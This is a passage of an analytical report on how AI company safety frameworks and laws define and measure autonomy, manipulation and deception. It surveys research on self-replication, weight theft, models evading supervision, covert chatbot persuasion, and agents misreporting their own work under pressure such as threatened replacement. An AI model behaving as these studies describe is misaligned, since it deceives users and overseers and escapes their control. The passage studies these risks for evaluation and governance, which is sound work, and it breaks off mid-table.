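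GPT-5 would have exceeded a two-hour threshold at 50% success but fallen well below it at 80%. The better success rate to use depends on the danger. Someone who can retry a harmful project many times may need only a small chance of success, while a model that has to avoid detection at every step needs to be much more reliable. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them well.

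"Half the time" also hides differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous project of that length might resemble the tasks GPT-5 always completed.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of an automatic check. The human times come from professionals who were new to the project, so an experienced employee would probably be faster. In other fields METR found similar growth but different horizons, so a horizon for software is weak evidence about running a business or evading the police.

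The measure is also becoming less precise for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those are estimated rather than measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A 24-hour threshold would fall inside the interval for Opus 4.6 and above the range METR considers reliable.

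*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the time horizons depend on the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the measure is much better for forecasting a trend than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

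Equal multiples of a time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

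METR has since broadened its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that long time horizons on checkable software tasks overstate what models can do when a task requires judgement, though they don't show by how much.

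### Tests of replication

Replication tests usually divide the process into parts, because letting a model copy itself across the real internet would be reckless. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when testers used only the hardest version of each. Models could rent computers and steal weights with simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

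Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would score 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This rule makes sense for a warning, since one success could be enough to cause harm, but the scores are a poor estimate of whether the model could replicate from start to finish. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of four stages in a single attempt would complete all four about 6% of the time.

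The tasks also leave out a large part of the older thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 text required a model to survive profitably, which means earning more than it spends on computers, perhaps for months. Testing separate technical steps can't establish whether a model can do that. The model also follows instructions in these tests, so they measure a capability and provide little evidence about whether it would copy itself unasked.

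A high score on such a test could reasonably trigger closer study, as Anthropic's checkpoint did. A low score from early 2025 is no reassurance about a 2026 model, because models have since become much better at long software tasks.

### Measuring research speed

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on research by timing people who use it. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour performance in about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

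Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel. But the experiment can't show that a laboratory's progress has doubled, because it compares two AI models, while the thresholds compare AI with a period before it contributed much. The experiment also covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success, and the participants did not have to choose what to research.

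Companies also rely on staff surveys and internal records. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

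A later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far better access. Anthropic let the reviewers see internal data and interview staff, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores.

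Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the threshold is a doubling and the interval extends well below and well above 2, so the published figures don't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic must also judge whether the trend is likely to lead to even faster progress. A different index of capabilities could also give a different rate.

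The choice of company policy would matter even more. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, but an increase of 1.3 to 3 times would be close to its threshold and probably well short of OpenAI's.

### Acting without supervision

Supervision depends on the people who deploy a model as well as on the model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could cross that threshold by giving an existing model more access, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

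Tests can still show whether a model is able to escape its supervision. Google's stealth level concerns this ability and applies when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google considers a model's propensities separately when assessing the remaining risk.

Short tests can miss problems that appear only in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to build new evaluations and began monitoring whole runs. This is good evidence that records of real use can reveal problems that tests miss, although a company can collect such records only after taking some risk.

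OpenAI's 2025 framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims staff may use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. A test that underestimates how long a model can work alone would make other safeguards seem less necessary. The same framework links long-range autonomy to cybersecurity risk, a connection central to the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

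### What the word means in law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, says company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But lawmakers did not copy the companies' autonomy categories unchanged.

SB 53's general definition of an AI model describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The definition sets no minimum level, so an autonomy score cannot determine whether the law covers a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised action but does not use the word "autonomy".

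Annex XIII of the AI Act lists autonomy among the Commission's criteria for designating models but doesn't define the term. A time horizon, a replication score or an estimate of research speed could plausibly serve as evidence, and officials would have to decide how much weight to give each.

The Code of Practice uses "autonomy" both for a capability and for a degree of human oversight. It lists self-replication and automated AI research separately, much as OpenAI now does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code's four main risks and has risk tiers for "loss of control" but none for autonomy. An auditor looking for OpenAI's autonomy evidence in Europe should therefore probably start under loss of control.

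### Which thresholds the tests can support

| Evidence | What it can reasonably support | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A warning that a model can do long, well-specified software tasks | Whether a model can replicate, do original research or be trusted without supervision |
| Replication tasks | A checkpoint that prompts closer testing | Whether a model could survive and pay its own way |
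| Timed research experiments | A comparison of two models on one kind of research work | Whether AI progress as a whole has doubled |
| A company's rate of progress | Anthropic's and Google's acceleration thresholds, with expert judgement about the cause | Close cases, because the estimates are imprecise |
| Records of long internal runs | A decision to restrict access or add monitoring | How a model would behave with more access |

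The time horizon is the most developed of these measures, but none of the current thresholds for AI research refers to it. It came closest to a policy threshold in Anthropic's older test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. An auditor who finds a time horizon under the heading "autonomy" should ask which of the policy's thresholds, if any, it is supposed to inform.

Google's acceleration level largely avoids the problem of proxy tasks because it depends on whether AI has already sped up progress. Google says it may use information about its own progress, since it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research than it does. However, this evidence arrives only once the acceleration has begun, and outsiders can seldom check it.

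### Was splitting the category a mistake?

OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from the rest of model autonomy mainly because self-improvement poses a distinct danger, a rapid and hard-to-track rise in capabilities, and because it needs different evaluations. The evidence on tests supports the separation, since replication tasks and measures of research speed have little in common and one score for both would be hard to interpret. Separate headings also make it harder for a company to cite a good result on coding tasks as evidence that a model can't copy itself.

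Critics object mainly to what happened to the other parts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz strongly disliked moving long-range autonomy and replication out of the tracked list. Discussing persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework altogether, Mowshowitz argued that a company should track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. The argument applies at least as well to replication. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and replicate profitably was Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the risk. Under the 2025 policy, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category, and OpenAI would still have to write a threshold and decide what to do when a model reaches it.

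OpenAI answers that the threats from long-range autonomy and replication were not yet understood well enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. A badly designed threshold could needlessly halt useful work, and Anthropic had already concluded that its early replication threshold was too low to justify the safeguards attached to it. Long-range autonomy also still had some effect, because a model that is High or Critical in a tracked category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment.

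The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. OpenAI could have split the category and still tracked all three parts, so the case for separate tests does not justify removing the thresholds. The case for removing them depends on whether a rough threshold is better than none while researchers study the threat. For replication, a checkpoint like Anthropic's seems better than either extreme, because a false alarm leads only to further testing. The critics' case is weaker for long-range autonomy, since customers pay for a model's ability to work alone for a long time, and that ability becomes dangerous mostly when combined with something else, such as hacking skill or weak supervision.

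## Persuasion and manipulation

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it kept most of what "model autonomy" had covered but removed "persuasion" entirely. Thirteen months later, OpenAI addressed the subject again as "harmful manipulation" in a different document, written to meet legal requirements.

Manipulation is a narrower category than persuasion, which covers any attempt to change what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and classes deception as a special case of it. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate statistics has persuaded her without manipulating her. A company that changes a label from "persuasion" to "manipulation"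 therefore narrows the stated category, even if it keeps the same tests.

### How the category left and came back

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model rated Medium could write material about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. A model rated High could be as persuasive as a country's most influential figures, such as senior political leaders, and one rated Critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

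OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The last seems the most likely, since changing public opinion takes time and people can change their minds back. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a published description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

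Three months later, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, where the targets are either large groups of people or those who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

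In September 2025, Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* described this as a new category for "persuasiveness" and noted that OpenAI had removed a category of that name earlier in the year. The comparison treats "harmful manipulation" and "persuasiveness" as interchangeable, though it is fair as a summary of the news.

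### What OpenAI's new framework contains

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. The new document is both the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code.

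OpenAI defines harmful manipulation there as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The unusual phrase "strategic distortion" appears in both texts, which is good evidence that OpenAI took it from the Code. But OpenAI's definition mentions neither beliefs nor high-stakes decision-makers. If a model privately misled a finance minister about a bank's solvency, the case would clearly fit the Code's definition but only loosely fit OpenAI's.

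The framework then sets out three tiers, each with a description and examples, for each of three risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation has only one paragraph. OpenAI warns there that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't describe a tier. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than evaluations before release. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation.

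The public text therefore specifies no test or threshold for the label. A model could double its score on every existing persuasion test without triggering anything specific to manipulation.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is where its practices sometimes go beyond the law. On manipulation, however, the legal document goes further. It builds on the Preparedness Framework but adds a category for manipulation, which the framework does not cover.

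The category almost certainly comes from Europe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. California's requirement that a developer comply with its own framework probably adds little here either, because OpenAI promised so little.

The Code requires signatories to set out risk tiers, but OpenAI's public summary has none for manipulation. The full framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office, may contain them, so outsiders can't conclude that OpenAI has breached the Code.

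### Google's threshold

Google's framework does have a threshold, also marked as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through conversation in situations Google has identified as high-stakes, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Researchers can run experiments to test whether a model changes beliefs, but testing whether severe harm follows would be unethical, so someone at Google has to judge that.

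If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and obtain internal approval before releasing the model. Google recommends only a moderate level of security for the model's weights, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. Under its "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, OpenAI may have treated the same slowness as a reason to stop tracking the risk.

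Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. Google recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a Gemini model that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how many people in each group changed their views, signed a petition or offered to donate.

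The report expresses each comparison as an odds ratio. If 40% of the chatbot group and 25% of the flashcard group signed a petition, the odds would be 0.40/0.60 and 0.25/0.75, and the ratio would be 2. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the flashcards on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly from each other in statistical tests.

Under the same label, Google also counted how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, but its success rate was about the same. Google based its decision mainly on success, because the threshold concerns what a malicious user could achieve. It concluded that the model was not near its alert threshold, at which it would investigate further. The report doesn't give the alert threshold's value, so outsiders can't check how near the model was.

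The finding of no difference between the models is also limited by the study's size. If the 421 people in the chatbot group were divided evenly between the two models, and about half of them changed in the way Google was measuring, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points and would often have missed a smaller one.

### A codeword game

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Harmful manipulation". It describes the danger as models that are superhuman at manipulating beliefs, which someone might use for large disinformation campaigns. The section reports one test, a game called MakeMeSay that OpenAI had used earlier. One model receives a codeword and tries to get a second model to say it within 15 turns. It loses if the second model guesses the codeword, and it may not say the word itself.

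Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small xAI model, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly on such a simple test is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

That inference holds only if persuading people requires the skill the game tests. The game rewards steering a conversation while hiding the purpose. No person takes part, and nobody's beliefs change. A model could be poor at getting another player to say "umbrella" and still be very good at arguing for a tax cut.

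There is some direct evidence of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on people, including Grok 4.20. As a group, the models changed more minds than champion debaters did. The headline results pool the models, so they don't show how persuasive Grok was by itself, but they make its low score in a word game much less reassuring.

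### Changing minds in one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or Oxford, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

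The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

The advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information. AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with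 their sense that the other side had made things up.

When a model persuades people by making many claims, whether it manipulated them depends on which claims changed their minds. By the definition Akbulut and colleagues use, presenting many accurate facts is mostly rational persuasion, while presenting many invented ones is manipulation. A score for attitude change does not distinguish between the two.

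Five to ten months later, AI's effect among the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A test that measures opinions right after a conversation would greatly overstate lasting influence.

In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. Giving away real money is better evidence of influence than moving a slider, though a small gift to a children's charity is very different from the harm that concerns regulators. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

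Under OpenAI's 2023 levels, staff would have had to decide whether GPT-5.4, one of the models in these experiments, had reached High, even though debating champions are not senior political leaders and text chat is only one setting. If they had decided that it had, OpenAI could not have deployed it without safeguards that lowered the risk to Medium.

### Techniques and success

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in March 2026, expanded the test that Google had used for Gemini 3 Pro. It had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

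Researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it talk to two groups of participants. For one group, they told it to use manipulative techniques. For the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers then used another language model to search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

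When explicitly instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% without those explicit instructions. The two versions were still about equally successful on public policy. On investments, the version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views but was no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more preferences.

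People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more change. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone.

A count of manipulative techniques is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of influence, but it can still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it works, because it undermines a person's freedom to decide. The 8.8% would matter to a regulator who shares that view, but might not matter to one who cares only about outcomes.

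The study uses two names for its efficacy measure. A footnote explains that the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. Elsewhere, the study calls the same kind of measure "manipulative efficacy", as does Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. That name wrongly implies that the test isolates manipulation.

Results also varied by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US showing a significant difference. A company that tested only British participants would have little basis for predicting effects in India. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, introduces the materials as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but cautions in the same paragraph that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

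Other researchers measure only whether a model is willing to try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions and found that GPT and Claude models had become less willing, while Gemini had become more willing. Such a change would hardly affect whether a model meets Google's threshold, which depends on whether persuasion succeeds.

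### Eight weeks of hidden influence

All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation, but outside a study someone has to start one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it covertly takes a side.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it. For the first four weeks, it did not try to change their views on the policy under study, universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). In a side experiment in the third week, it presented a favourable view of social media to some of them. In weeks five to twelve, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, while the other participants used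 an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of those who had used the unmodified chatbot had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert influence | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

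The covert effect on the broader attitude scale was only just statistically significant, and the interval for the one-point change includes zero.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity explains only part of the tenfold difference between the covert group's average effect and the effect of an open conversation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each person who heard the argument, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor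 of about two, and weaker influence on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five.

The covert messages were much shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters as well, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while weeks could pass between a covert remark and the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large (0.099), though this comparison is less reliable because participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

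Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably have more influence but lose more customers.

A small average effect can still matter in a large population. In a referendum with 10 million voters, 3 million of whom used such a chatbot, a real one-point shift would move 30,000 votes from one side to the other and could reverse any result with a margin below 60,000. The researchers chose basic income because opinions on it are fairly easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

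### What the tests leave out of the Code's definition

| Test | What the score measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MakeMeSay, used by xAI | Whether another model says a codeword | People, and any change in belief |
| Attitude change, Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions before and after a chat | Whether the influence distorts, and how many people it would reach |
| Donations, Hackenburg and colleagues | Pence given to a charity | Harm, distortion and reach |
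| Manipulative techniques, Akbulut and colleagues | Share of responses that contain one | Whether anyone is influenced |
| Belief and behaviour, Akbulut and colleagues | Odds of a change compared with reading cards | Effects on groups and society, and use of AI to write propaganda |
| Covert influence, Velez and colleagues | Average effect over eight weeks of use | Coordinated campaigns |

The participants in these tests were members of the public, many of them paid survey-takers, and none of the tests involved people who make high-stakes decisions. There is little reason to assume that a central banker or a safety engineer would respond the same way. Such people may know more about the subject, but they may also rely on one AI adviser every day. They would be difficult to test because they are few and their time is expensive. A company could at least run the experiment on its own staff who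 approve model releases.

"Distortion" is also hard to measure, because researchers would have to decide what people would believe if nobody had misled them. Counting false claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, is a reasonable start, but it would miss a campaign that used only true, carefully selected facts.

Reach, meaning how often persuasive content gets to users, is easier to measure, but only Velez and colleagues measured it. They recommend that future evaluations record both reach and how persuasive the content is. A company could estimate reach from its own records, but mostly after release.

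### Was OpenAI right to drop the category?

That last point supports OpenAI's argument for monitoring. If influence depends largely on who uses a model and for what, a test before release can't establish how much influence the model will have. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an anonymous safety researcher from outside the company who agreed that persuasion was hard to evaluate before deployment. The researcher also considered it more amorphous than the danger of biological weapons or hacking, and so thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle it.

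Critics in the same article objected to the decision. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models approached it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade "deception", though that was not the category's name.

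Bogen's worry looks better founded after the 2026 experiments. AI systems are now more persuasive than experts in written exchanges, and OpenAI has no published threshold for this ability. Google ran tests with human participants as part of its pre-release assessment, so the claim that persuasion can't be tested before release is too strong. Those tests were imperfect, but they could have revealed a large jump in persuasiveness between models.

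Monitoring can catch customers who use a model for propaganda, but it offers little protection if the company itself steers users, which is the case that Velez and colleagues simulated. They suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. The evidence favours monitoring as the main safeguard, with a modest test before release as a warning. Such a test would cost little compared with training a leading model.

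### Did regulation keep the category alive?

The Code very probably led OpenAI to adopt at least the name "manipulation". The company had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, but after the Code required companies to address manipulation, OpenAI included it in the document it wrote to comply, in language close to the Code's. Nothing in that document suggests that new test results prompted the change.

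Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament feared that a draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version could have left manipulation out, and OpenAI would then have had no evident legal reason to mention it.

The case is weaker for Google. Its threshold came two months after the Code, which fits the same explanation, but Flynn and colleagues say the threshold builds on Google's own research into how AI manipulates people. The threshold also led to experiments and a published decision about a particular model.

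Since returning to the subject, OpenAI has so far offered a definition and expressed a preference for monitoring. The 2023 category had levels, and a High rating could have stopped a release. The AI Office is best placed to find out whether anything comparable exists now, because it receives the unredacted framework and could ask OpenAI which result, if any, would count as too much manipulation.

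## Deception

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but the glossary of the EU's Code of Practice defines it much more broadly, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A model can fit this definition without intending to mislead anyone, and even without having information that contradicts its answer. Many researchers use a narrower definition that requires something like intent, because they worry mainly about models that hide what they are doing from the people overseeing them.

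The Code also uses "deception" for a capability, a propensity, a source of loss of control and a means of manipulation, so a provider that reports a low deception score should specify which of these the score measures.

### One false answer under five definitions

Suppose a model falsely tells a user that there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the same false claim can have three different causes. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible guess. It may have seen mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement, which is called sycophancy. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief helps it achieve.

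Shi and colleagues define deception much as the Code does and divide it by origin. They call the guess and the sycophantic answer "behavioural" deception, a side effect of training, and the third answer "strategic" deception. To show that deception is strategic, a tester needs evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it gave the false answer for that reason.

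Two other papers use narrower definitions. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation in pursuit of the model's objectives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) covers only strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. It excludes hallucinations and falsehoods that a model knowingly tells without deceptive intent.

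| Definition | The model guesses | The model agrees to please | The model wants to keep the user engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Deception, if systematic | Deception, if systematic | Deception, if systematic |
| Shi and colleagues | Behavioural deception, if systematic | Behavioural deception, if systematic | Strategic deception |
| Xu and colleagues | Probably not deception | Unclear | Deception |
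| Smith and colleagues | Not strategic deception | Usually not strategic deception | Strategic deception |
| SB 53's incident clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 excludes all three because its clause concerns deception of the developer, and this model misled a user.

The word "systematically" is also vague. One false answer about one supplement would not be deception under the Code, but the definition doesn't specify how frequent errors must be to count as systematic. The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate as a separate propensity, so a lawyer could argue that its drafters did not mean deception to include ordinary hallucination. That argument isn't conclusive, because other items in the Code's lists overlap.

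The best definition of deception depends on the duty. A patient who buys a useless supplement loses the same money whether or not the model intended to deceive, so intent matters little for consumer protection. Intent matters more for loss of control. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy and train models to do it less, whereas a strategically deceptive model with situational awareness might undermine the measurements.

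### What deception benchmarks test

Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks by what the model misrepresents, how it does so, whom it misleads, and whether the deception is behavioural or strategic. All 50 test fabrication, or stating something false. Only nine test omission, or leaving out something the reader needed to know. Three touch on "pragmatic distortion", in which a model misleads people with true statements, but none makes it the main subject.

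Of the benchmarks, 42% concern claims about the outside world and 58% concern behavioural deception. Most benchmarks labelled as tests of deception therefore test for errors that require no motive. The team took its categories from the same literature it classified, and another team might code some benchmarks differently. But only a very different coding would reverse the finding on fabrication.

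Fabrication is the easiest kind of deception to score, because the tester only needs to know the right answer. To test omission, the tester has to decide in advance what the model should have mentioned. To test distortion, someone has to judge what a reader would infer. An overseer needs to test for both omission and distortion, because an agent can mislead without stating anything false, for example by skipping the one check it would fail and then reporting that every check it ran was successful.

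Combining the two kinds under one label can hide worse behavior. Suppose a company's deception test has 80 factual questions and 20 tasks in which the model can hide a failure. The old model gets 24 questions wrong and hides 4 failures, for a deception rate of 28%. The new model gets 8 questions wrong and hides 10 failures, for a rate of 18%. The rate falls even though the new model hides half of its failures, up from a fifth. Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, such a drop would help a provider argue that its new model is at least as safe as the old one.

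### How inducements change the scores

DecepEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether AI agents misreport their own work. It has 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Each pair has a neutral version with routine instructions and an induced version that adds one of four conditions, which the researchers adapted from theories of why people commit fraud:

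- *pressure*, such as a warning that a missed deadline may lead to replacement;
- *incentive*, such as a better ranking;
- *opportunity*, such as a system that accepts the agent's word that it has reviewed a file;
- *conflict*, such as an order to preserve a conclusion that new evidence contradicts.

The facts, files and tools are otherwise the same. In a typical case, a tool's output shows that a file does not exist, and the evaluation measures whether the agent reports having downloaded it. The figures below show the percentage of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one.

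| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long-running work |
|---|---|---|---|
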